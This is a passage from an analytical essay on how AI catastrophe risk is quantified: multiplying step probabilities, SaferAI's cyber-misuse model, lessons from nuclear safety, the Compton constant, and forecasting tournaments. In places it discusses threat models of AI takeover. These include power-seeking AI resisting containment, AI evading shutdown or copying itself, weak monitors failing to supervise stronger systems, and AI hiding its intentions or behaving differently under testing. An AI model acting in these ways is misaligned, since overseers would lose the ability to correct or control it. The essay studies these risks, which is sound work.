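A chain can handle this correctly if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. Once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the second step should get 82% and, if that happens too, the third should get 89%. Multiplying the three gives 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, or 36.5% again. Carlsmith asks for conditional probabilities of this kind. But people have to imagine a world in which several things have already gone badly, and they may not revise their other beliefs enough to fit it.

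There is a little evidence that they don't. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using an adapted version of the six steps. It also asked them directly how likely AI out of human control is to cause a catastrophe if someone builds human-level AI. The direct answers averaged 23.2%, while multiplying the averages for the steps gave 18.7%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Both gaps are in the direction the critics predict, but they are modest, and the direct answers could be the ones that are wrong.

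In the discussion *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, Carlsmith replies that refusing to split a claim is also dangerous, because it can hide how many separate things have to be true. This seems right, since a vivid story about an AI takeover may feel 30% likely to someone who has never noticed that it depends on six assumptions.

The estimate also depends on whether the questions are about how a catastrophe could happen or how it could be avoided. Suppose a forecaster has only vague feelings about each step and tends to say 60%. Her answers imply a 4.7% risk if six things have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, but a 95.3% risk if six things have to go right for humanity to avoid one. One reviewer complained that the chain covers how humanity might fail but not what it would take to reach safety. Carlsmith added an appendix with versions that have fewer premises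 and versions that argue for safety as well as for catastrophe. Anyone who publishes a chain should do the same, because if the totals differ widely, much of the answer comes from how the questions are laid out.

### What uncertainty about each step does

Carlsmith gives one number for each step, but someone who says 40% might easily have said 10% or 70%. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker, examines the effect of including that uncertainty in the model. Its author, who has a background in health economics, borrowed the method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no aliens.

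For each step, a computer picks one of the 42 respondents' answers at random, then multiplies the chosen answers together. After 5,000 rounds, just over half of the results were below 3%, but about 5% were 50% or higher. The essay's headline figure is 1.6%.

A smaller example shows why so many results are low. Take three steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%.

| Steps at 90% | Share of cases | Risk |
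|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |

A low probability at one step is enough to make the product small, because later steps can't raise it, even at 100%. Half of the cases therefore have a risk below 1%. But the mean of all the cases is 12.5%, the same result as giving each step its average of 50% and multiplying. These two results are always equal when the steps are drawn independently, so uncertainty about the steps changes the shape of the distribution but not its mean.

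The essay gets its much lower figure by summarising the 5,000 results with the geometric mean of odds, which gives very small probabilities a lot of influence. The ordinary mean of the same results is about 9.7%, six times the essay's figure.

A reader objected with an example about coins. Suppose you flip a fair coin. If it lands heads, you flip a second coin that lands heads 99% of the time. If it lands tails, you flip one that lands heads 1% of the time. The chance that the second flip gives heads is 50%, the ordinary mean of 99% and 1%. The geometric mean is 9.9%. The geometric mean for tails is also 9.9%, so the two don't add up to 100%.

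The reply was that the essay had averaged odds, not probabilities, and for this pair of coins the geometric mean of odds does give 50%. The reader accepted that but changed the numbers. If the second coin lands heads either 1% or 49% of the time, the true chance is 25%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 9%. Suppose a bet pays $80 on heads and loses $20 on tails. On average, it gains $5 if the chance of heads is 25% and loses $11 if the chance is 9%, so a person who trusted the lower figure would turn down a good bet.

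The reader is right. The essay's own results include a 5% chance of being in a world where the risk is at least 50%, which alone contributes at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, more than the 1.6% reported. The geometric mean of odds can be a sensible way to pool several people's forecasts, but the essay presents its results as the chances of living in safer or more dangerous worlds, and the ordinary mean is the correct one for those. It is also strange to call 1.6% the community's best guess when almost every respondent gave a higher figure. The headline figure was also sensitive to extreme answers, rising to about 7% when the author left them out, including the lowest tenth.

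He has a better argument for publishing the whole distribution. Suppose a buyer hears that houses in the neighbourhood have a 10% chance of fire each year, then learns that a bad electrician wired some of them. Those houses have a 50% chance of fire and the rest have 1%. It would be silly for her to buy insurance based on the 10% average when she could find out who wired the house. Similarly, a funder might learn more from studying whether people could contain a misbehaving AI than from refining the overall average. This was the only step on which the survey's experts and non-experts differed much. The experts gave a 75.9% chance that such a system would go on to disempower humanity, compared with 57% for the whole group.

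### From test scores to damage

SaferAI, a research organisation, has tried to connect its estimates to measurable quantities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks by criminals and governments that use AI, and measures the harm as economic damage in dollars per year. Far more data exist for this area than for AI takeover.

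The team starts by combining types of attacker, target and attack. Its example lists give 560 combinations, but many are unrealistic. For example, amateurs rarely attack well-guarded military systems. The team keeps nine scenarios, mostly of kinds that have happened before. This could leave out a new kind of attack, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars. The team accepts that risk for a forecast covering the next 12 months, but it would be much harder to accept in a forecast to 2070.

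For each scenario, the expected damage is

attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success.

If 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed and each success costs $1 million, the expected damage is $20 million a year. The team splits the probability of success into smaller steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. But the experts may each have a different attack in mind, so their answers might not fit together into any attack that could really happen.

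The next step is to estimate every quantity for a world without AI, using incident reports and past cases. To test whether outside reviewers would notice mistakes, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. Other modellers could copy this test, although it involved only one reviewer and doesn't show that he would have caught smaller errors.

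To link the estimates to AI, the team used two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for measuring what an AI system can do. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at a particular step of the attack if it had access to an AI and a given task was the hardest that the AI could solve more than nine times out of ten. The answers for about five tasks gave points on a curve, and the team filled in the values between them. When a company releases a new model, anyone can look up its benchmark score and read a new risk estimate off the curve without assembling another panel of experts.

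That makes the method quick to update, but the curve is still expert opinion. Although a model's score on Cybench is measured, nobody has measured how much more often a ransomware gang succeeds when it uses a model with that score.

The steps form a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which events affect the probability of which others. If an attacker can get in by either of two independent routes, the chance of getting in is

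1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

If an attacker has a 10% chance of tricking an employee and, independently, a 20% chance of exploiting a software flaw, the chance that at least one works is 28%. If the attacker then has a 50% chance of installing the harmful program, the attack succeeds 14% of the time. A network can therefore include alternative routes, which Carlsmith's chain can't. Modellers can also add a "leak" term, a probability for all the routes nobody thought of. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, so the objection about omitted routes also applies to their model.

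Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation turns the experts' uncertainty into a range for the total. The computer repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws one value for each quantity from that expert's ranges and calculates the damage. In the $20 million example, suppose the experts' 90% ranges go from half to twice the central value for the first three quantities, and from a third of the central value to three times it for the damage per success. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the 90% range for the total is about $4 million to $100 million. If all four quantities tend to be too high or too low together, it is about $0.8 million to $480 million.

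The team left out factors that affect which of these is closer to the truth. More criminals will probably try an attack once it works more often, but the methodology paper says the model doesn't include this effect. The paper also warns that the simulation probably underestimates the total when a few enormous attacks cause most of the damage.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI systems available at the time than without AI. It was higher still with a hypothetical system that could do every task in the benchmarks. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more from AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and publish them mainly so that others can criticize them. The direction of the results is more believable than any particular dollar figure.

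### Language models as simulated experts

Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for only one of the nine scenarios. Completing a single scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, and suitable people are rare. For the other eight, the team used a language model. The team wrote five detailed profiles, including one of a specialist in simulated attacks on large companies, and instructed the model to answer as each person in turn. They then took the simple average of the five answers.

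The team tested this substitute in several ways before relying on it. The model could use the descriptions of Cybench tasks to identify which were hard for people. It estimated a higher chance of success for attackers who had a more capable AI, and its estimates changed in a sensible direction when the attackers or the defences became stronger. Its answers closely followed those of one of two groups of human experts. Two benchmarks that measure similar skills also led to estimates within 3.6 percentage points of each other for the same AI systems.

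Most of these tests check whether the estimates are consistent, but consistent estimates can still be wrong. The comparison with people is more informative, and its results were mixed. The language model's probability estimates were close to those of the nine experts. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, it often predicted a much smaller effect of AI than the experts did, and the gap was larger for more capable AI. One reason in the model's output was that hacking puzzles are a poor guide to real attacks. This is a fair point, and it may mean that the experts overestimated the effect.

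The simulated experts were also more certain than the human ones, especially about very capable AI. That should make us suspicious, because we have the least evidence there. Agreement among five profiles of one model is a poor measure of how uncertain the answer is, as it was with the 241 language models that gave similar odds of extinction. Simulated experts look useful for a first draft that people then correct, and the team had a human expert check all the simulated estimates for implausible ones. They don't solve the shortage of experts, because human answers were needed to find where the model's differed.

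### What happened when engineers did this for reactors

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they had to estimate the chance of a kind of accident that had hardly ever happened. They used two kinds of diagram. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as a loss of cooling, and works backwards to every combination of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a burst pipe, and works forwards through what could happen next, such as whether the emergency cooling starts and, if it doesn't, whether the containment building holds.

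The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, usually cited as WASH-1400, was the first large-scale use of both, according to Jackson and colleagues. A team led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen analysed two American reactors and estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The study's summary became famous for estimating that 100 nuclear plants were as likely as a meteor strike to kill 1,000 people in a given year, a chance of one in a million.

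In 1978, a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The group approved of the method and wanted the commission to use it more. But it could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. It also criticised the summary as a poor description of the study. In January 1979, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

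Such estimates can be too low if they leave out shared causes of failure. If a reactor has two cooling pumps, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed, the chance that both fail independently is one in a million. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of something that disables both, the total is about 1 in 10,000, or 100 times as high. A failure with a shared cause happened in 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, when a worker looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that burned through the cables of several safety systems.

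Two months after the commission withdrew its endorsement, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down following a stuck valve and a series of operator mistakes. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as important dangers, so the accident made the method look better, even though the study's numbers were in doubt. Regulators then had operators examine each plant individually, so that they no longer had to treat two reactors as typical of all the others. The commission's next major study, completed in 1990, covered five plants, used formal expert panels where data were lacking, and reported the spread of possible results along with the averages.

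People can also compare such estimates with the actual record. Power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, with five well-known meltdowns (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), or about 1 in 4,000 per reactor per year. The comparison with the estimate of 1 in 20,000 is crude because the designs differ, but it shows that the estimate was roughly the right size, though perhaps too low.

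For AI, there is much less information to build such a model from. Engineers know how often a type of pump fails because thousands of them have been running for decades, and they have drawings that show what each part does. Touzet and colleagues point out that developers have no such blueprint of an AI system, because an automated training process produces its internal structure. There is also no known rate at which AI systems fail to have the right goals. Nuclear regulators can demand that certain accidents be physically impossible, or that a plant be designed to survive them, but nobody yet knows how to give such a guarantee for a large language model.

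Carlsmith describes another advantage of reactors. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but a power-seeking AI would actively resist efforts to contain it. The probability that a safety measure works would then depend on what the system knows about it, so even a hundred tests without incident might be weak evidence that the measure would work when needed.

### The Compton constant

In May 2025, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark told the Guardian that before building a very powerful AI, companies should calculate the probability that it escapes human control, rather than just say they feel good about it. He calls this probability the Compton constant and puts it at about 90%. He argued that if several companies calculated it and agreed, this would create the political will for common safety rules.

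The name refers to Arthur Compton, a senior physicist in the American atomic bomb project. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of an atomic explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, release more heat and set the whole atmosphere on fire. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction could not keep itself going.

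The probability that people associate with this calculation came later. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the figure turned out slightly lower. Bethe rejected this account because, in his view, the calculation had shown that ignition was impossible, and there was never a probability of three in a million. The physicists were not completely sure, though. A 1946 report by Teller and two colleagues reached the same reassuring conclusion but recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support.

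The original calculation compared two quantities of energy, using physics that people could test on a small scale. Tegmark and three of his students have looked for something similar. They had weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones in four games and measured how often the supervision worked. On the rating scale that chess players use, a player rated 400 points higher would normally take about 91% of the points. With a gap of that size, the weaker side succeeded about 52% of the time in a debating game and 9 to 14% of the time in the other three.

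These measurements are real and discouraging, but getting from them to a 90% chance of losing control also requires assuming that the games resemble actual supervision, that the gap will be that large, and that people would go ahead anyway. Someone who disagrees with the last assumption could accept every experimental result and still estimate 10%. Tegmark's demand is reasonable if it means that companies must publish their models and assumptions, but the comparison with physics is misleading if it means that they can calculate a constant the way physicists calculate the energy balance of heated air.

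### Gaps that the modellers themselves see

Jackson and colleagues describe a 2026 workshop whose 22 experts could not point to an agreed way of building these models. SaferAI models separate attack scenarios. Jackson and colleagues have proposed a single network that represents a whole system of attackers and defenders and estimates whether the danger crosses a limit that regulators have set. Other researchers use fault trees, or broad bands of probability instead of exact figures. If two teams model the same danger in different ways and get 1% and 10%, it is hard to tell whether they disagree about AI or have only built their models differently.

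Correlations between quantities remain a problem in all of these models. A model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten quantities has 45. Most current models assume no correlations, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Adding detail to a model can therefore make it less reliable, unless someone also estimates how the new parts depend on the old ones. The arrows in a standard Bayesian network also can't form a loop, so the network can't directly show attackers improving, defenders responding and attackers adapting again.

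The participants were also dissatisfied with the data. Benchmarks can show that an AI system has an ability, but not how often criminals would use it or how much harm they would do. Systems may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Incident databases depend on what companies choose to report, and public lists of software flaws usually don't record whether an attacker used AI.

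SaferAI's method needs an estimate of the damage that attackers would do without AI. For now, researchers can take it from older cases, but as more attackers use AI undetected, new attacks carried out without AI will probably become harder to identify. Researchers may then have to recruit volunteers and compare those who work with AI to those who work without it.

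## Are these probabilities reliable enough to guide policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no tested method exists for estimating the probability of extinction from AI, so a government that relies on one of these estimates is relying on a guess.

They object to governments restricting people on the basis of extinction forecasts, but not to researchers or companies making those forecasts. This is a narrower objection than the title suggests. In the 2026 reissue, they write that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good, and that Narayanan advises LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

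They think a forecaster could persuade a sceptic in three ways. She could count similar past events, calculate the risk from an accepted theory, or point to her own record of good judgment.

### Counting similar events

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of a group of similar drivers, called a reference class. No reference class is uniquely correct, because the insurer could choose drivers of the same age, in the same city or with the same car. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that this choice might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice is harder in politics. No country had left the euro before 2015, but Philip Tetlock points out that a Greek exit could still count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

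People have tried to estimate the probability of extinction from AI by comparing it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

When no single reference class fits well, a forecaster can use several imperfect ones to get a range, but the range is enormous. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests an extinction risk of about 0.01% per century. What happened to large mammals in Australia and the Americas after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived suggests a risk well over 50%. To choose between these classes, the forecaster has to decide whether a century with advanced AI would be more like an ordinary century or more like the arrival of humans. That is the original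 disagreement, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right about this premise.

### Calculating from a theory

Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids even though nobody has seen one cause a global catastrophe. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can extrapolate to the large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to ruin farming worldwide.

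The main unknowns with AI are how the technology will progress and how governments will respond, and no equation describes either. Some researchers have estimated when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that assumption is correct, it can't be used to estimate whether people could control such an AI.

Risk models like Carlsmith's six-step model are no substitute for an accepted theory, because his reviewers reached very different overall probabilities from the same steps.

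The lack of a theory is also a problem for people who give very low numbers, because someone who says that nobody understands the danger can hardly be confident that it is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says that a risk estimate has to allow for the chance that it is wrong. Suppose a model puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is badly mistaken and the real risk is 5%. The overall risk is then about 0.05%, or 500 times the model's figure.

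### Trusting a good forecaster

The remaining option is to trust somebody's judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor first point out how far apart these judgments are. In the 2022 tournament, the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to see on the organisers' graph. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation rather than models. One suggestion was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

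Carissa Véliz, quoted in The Irish Times, draws a similar conclusion, writing that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". But even these critics find some estimates more credible than others. Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if we trust anyone's estimates, it should be the superforecasters'.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's past scores can't show whether the forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same except when it is below 1%, and then reports 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if each forecaster answers a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million questions to be 95% sure that the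 first gets the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

These huge figures depend on giving the two forecasters different questions. If both answer the same ones, luck affects them almost equally, and about 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. That falls to about 1,000 if the organiser uses only questions to which the cautious forecaster answers 1%. A test could therefore detect exaggeration in principle, but nobody has tested forecasters on 1,000 unrelated rare events, and someone who is good at predicting bank failures and sporting upsets may still be bad at predicting superintelligence.

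Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the numbers are too high. The logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% if the event happens, so they expect a forecaster with a wide range in mind to report the upper end of it. But this isn't really a bias. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, her best answer is the average, 5.05%, and she should also act on that figure.

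Their point about who becomes a forecaster is stronger. People often go into AI research because they believe that AI will change the world, and the forecasting community overlaps with the effective altruism movement. If election forecasters all favoured the party in power, a few elections would expose the bias, but forecasts of extinction can't be checked this way. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out most reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk because, they argue, those who want restrictions have to prove their case. That may be fair in a political debate, but estimating the risk requires considering both overestimates and underestimates.

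### What a government owes its citizens

The last, political premise is that a government has to justify restrictions to the people it restricts. Narayanan and Kapoor base it on the principle that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download, which would be a sacrifice for the people and companies that benefit from such models.

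The usual reply is that refusing to use a probability doesn't get rid of it. As Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter on forecasting, observes, every decision contains an implicit forecast. Suppose a safety measure costs $50 billion and would halve the risk *p* of a disaster that does $100 trillion of damage. The measure is worth its cost if

0.5 × *p* × $100 trillion > $50 billion,

which means that *p* has to be above 0.1%. A minister who rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the risk is lower than that, even if she has never mentioned a number. She may have other reasons, such as doubting that the measure would work, so her decision reveals only a rough limit.

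A rough limit may be enough. Somebody who puts the risk at 0.4% and somebody who puts it at 3% would both approve the measure, although their estimates differ about as much as those of superforecasters and AI experts did in 2022 on the risk of extinction. If the measure cost $1 trillion, *p* would have to be above 2% to justify it, and only the second person would approve. Estimates that are reliable enough to decide on a cheap policy can therefore be nearly useless for deciding on an expensive one.

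The principle about controversial beliefs also applies in both directions. A reasonable person can reject the belief that superintelligent AI would be safe, and a company that builds it exposes them to the danger anyway. Liberal states usually presume in favour of freedom, but that presumption has always been weaker for activities that endanger other people.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase existential risk. A reader commented that the uncertainty applies to their claim too. If nobody can estimate the risk, how do they know that restrictions would raise it? They could correctly answer that people sometimes know the direction of an effect without knowing its size, but their claim is still a forecast about extinction, and by their own standard they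 need to justify it. The same reader asked for policies that also do good if the risk is high, which seems fair.

Narayanan and Kapoor's most convincing example is Lina Khan, who, as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. They say this is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic. They think experts are turning vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

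### What forecasters got right and wrong about AI

Forecasts of AI's progress are easier to check, and their record is mixed. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* graded the tournament's participants on 38 short-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

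Both groups underestimated AI. The full study compares the probabilities they gave in 2022 to results that AI systems then achieved.

| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
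| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but not in technology generally, since they expected climate technology to improve more than it did.

The results surprised the experts less than the superforecasters. The experts gave the Olympiad result almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now trust the experts more on how fast AI improves. The other three rows should add little to that shift, because all four results depend on the same burst of progress and are closer to one observation than to four.

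The Institute's later panel made a similar mistake. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader of the post pointed out that 33% meant five problems out of 15, and that the four best earlier models had already solved three between them. AI did improve on the test, but by less than the percentages suggest.

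Accuracy about test scores, like accuracy on seed questions, is little evidence of accuracy about catastrophe, so these results don't establish that the forecasters' catastrophe figures are also too low. But they undermine one argument for preferring the superforecasters' low figures, because in this tournament the superforecasters were no more accurate than the experts overall and less accurate on AI.

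Forecasting a milestone correctly may not reveal much about its consequences either. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040. The forecasters' combined probability was 96%, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree with it, because the question defines human intelligence as performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They don't think passing those exams shows whether AI can replace a worker, let alone whether it will be dangerous.

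### Eight weeks of argument

If people disagreed only because they hadn't heard each other's arguments, a long conversation should reduce the disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, bringing together 11 people who were sceptical about the danger and 11 who were concerned in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, while all the concerned participants were experts in the field. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and in video calls, and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

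| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |

Even these small changes may have had little to do with the discussion, since many participants didn't attribute their revisions to the arguments. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so they hadn't simply misunderstood one another.

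The two groups also largely agreed that powerful AI is likely. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI will outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill every human and how well society would respond.

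The sceptics were 90% sure of powerful AI by 2100, so making them certain of it would raise their risk estimate only from 0.12% to about 0.13%. How fast they expect AI to advance matters far more. They gave a 30% chance that AI will cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, not far below the concerned group's 40%. If they have underestimated the speed of AI progress as badly as the XPT's superforecasters did in 2022, some of the danger they expect in later centuries may come in this one.

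Sceptics also began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began with the example of species that died out when humans arrived. The concerned group was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

Readers of the study disagreed about how to judge that last difference. One thought it was unavoidable, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can just point to the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade a group of proven forecasters is a very bad sign. That failure would be stronger evidence if the researchers had picked the forecasters at random. They picked people because they disagreed strongly, so it isn't surprising that many went on disagreeing. There was also a hint of social influence, since a change of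 mind among their own peers would be one of the most informative signs for both groups.

### Events that would change people's minds

The participants also looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group of testers will find an AI with abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the sides by only about 1.2 points.

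In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched for such events more systematically. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters for the probability that AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. Each person then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot. Some events applied only after others had happened, so the result looks like a tree. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if it did or didn't happen.

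A simplified version of their measure takes the average change in a forecaster's probability. Suppose she puts extinction at 2%. There is a 20% chance of an event that would raise this to 2.8%, and if the event doesn't happen, she will go down to 1.8%. On average, she will move by

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 percentage points.

If an infallible oracle told her whether AI would cause extinction, her estimate would move to 100% or 0%, an average change of 3.92 percentage points. The event is worth about 8% as much as the oracle. An event that would raise her estimate to 50% is worth only about 2% as much as the oracle, because it has just a 0.1% chance of happening.

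On the study's scale, the best question scored 6.3% of the maximum, while the best of ten popular questions from forecasting sites scored 0.28%. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The popular questions were fairly easy to beat, since the sites choose questions that people find interesting, not ones that predict extinction. The exact ratio is also not very reliable, because only eight people rated the questions, often in a hurry.

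A more serious drawback is that the most informative question was whether AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response fails. This would change people's minds, but a government that waited for it would act far too late. Earlier signs were less informative. One was whether, by 2050, developers have to spend more than $5 million disabling or destroying an AI that has sought power, for example by hacking or by acquiring significant resources. Harford mentions a hack of the AI company Hugging Face that was carried out with the help of language models. This sounds similar, but hacking alone wouldn't meet the condition.

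An event may also persuade one group but not the other. Superforecasters cared most about concrete harm, while experts also cared about whether researchers had learned to make advanced AI follow human goals. A breakthrough in that research could reassure the experts without changing the superforecasters' views.

### When the forecaster is an AI

Some forecasters are now language models, usually inside a program that plans the research and gives them tools. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes one that spent five minutes researching whether Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040 and put the chance at 7%.

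AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve soon. In July 2026, an AI model's score on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's standard test of forecasting, was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The AI company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest, and partway through the summer contest AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first. Telling the Future reports these results and sensibly compares them to exhibition matches, though its author works with Preseen.

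Metaculus also runs contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. The last gap could easily be luck. Individually, though, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

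How well a model forecasts also depends on the program around it. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that a good program improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. A model that does well in one tournament may therefore do worse in a different set-up.

Forecasts of AI progress are still unreliable. Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, that year. Alexander counts this forecast among their failures. Some experts aren't worried, since a 5% event should happen one time in twenty, and one unexpected burst of progress could explain many related misses. Others suspect that the usual technique of starting from past rates and adjusting a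 little doesn't work for AI. Researchers at the Institute told Alexander that telling a model to assume fast progress doesn't help either, because the model just raises all its AI estimates without working out the consequences.

### From small disasters to large ones

The Institute uses AI models to forecast catastrophes in its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), the dashboard that launched with an estimated 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. That figure is the median of four models' forecasts, which ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. All four models come from Anthropic or OpenAI, so these are not four independent forecasts. Human experts on LEAP gave 2% on a similar question.

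AIRO also covers much smaller harms. Its levels can be reached through deaths, illness or economic damage, and one level is set at 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in losses. Harford sees this as an advantage because people can observe the smaller losses and might learn something from them about the larger ones.

How much we could learn about catastrophes from small accidents depends on whether large disasters are bigger versions of small ones. Suppose AI accidents that kill at least 1,000 people happen once every ten years. The threshold for a catastrophe, about 800 million deaths, is 800,000 times as high. If every tenfold increase in deaths makes an event three times as rare, a catastrophe will happen about once in 6,500 years. If it makes an event ten times as rare, a catastrophe will happen about once in 8 million years. We can't tell which pattern is right from a handful of small accidents.

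There may be no such pattern for AI. Large asteroids obey the same physics as small ones, but an AI takeover would not be a larger version of a chatbot giving bad medical advice. People can notice most accidents and fix their causes, whereas a system that hides its intentions might cause none until it is too late to stop it.

Good scores on AIRO's smaller events would still be useful, because they would show that the models can read incident reports, keep up with the news and avoid obvious exaggeration. Establishing even this will take a long time, because weekly forecasts don't produce weekly results. For example, 52 weekly forecasts of whether a disaster happens by 2030 will all be scored against the same outcome.

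### What would happen under a different policy

Before passing a law, a government needs to know how much the law would change the risk. AIRO has begun to ask conditional questions, but the condition on the dashboard concerns technology rather than a law. Each model forecasts the best AI's score on a general index of ability six months later, then forecasts the risk on the assumption that the score is near the top of the predicted range. This assumption raises the combined forecast of a catastrophe by 2030 from 0.47% to about 0.67%, a factor of 1.42.

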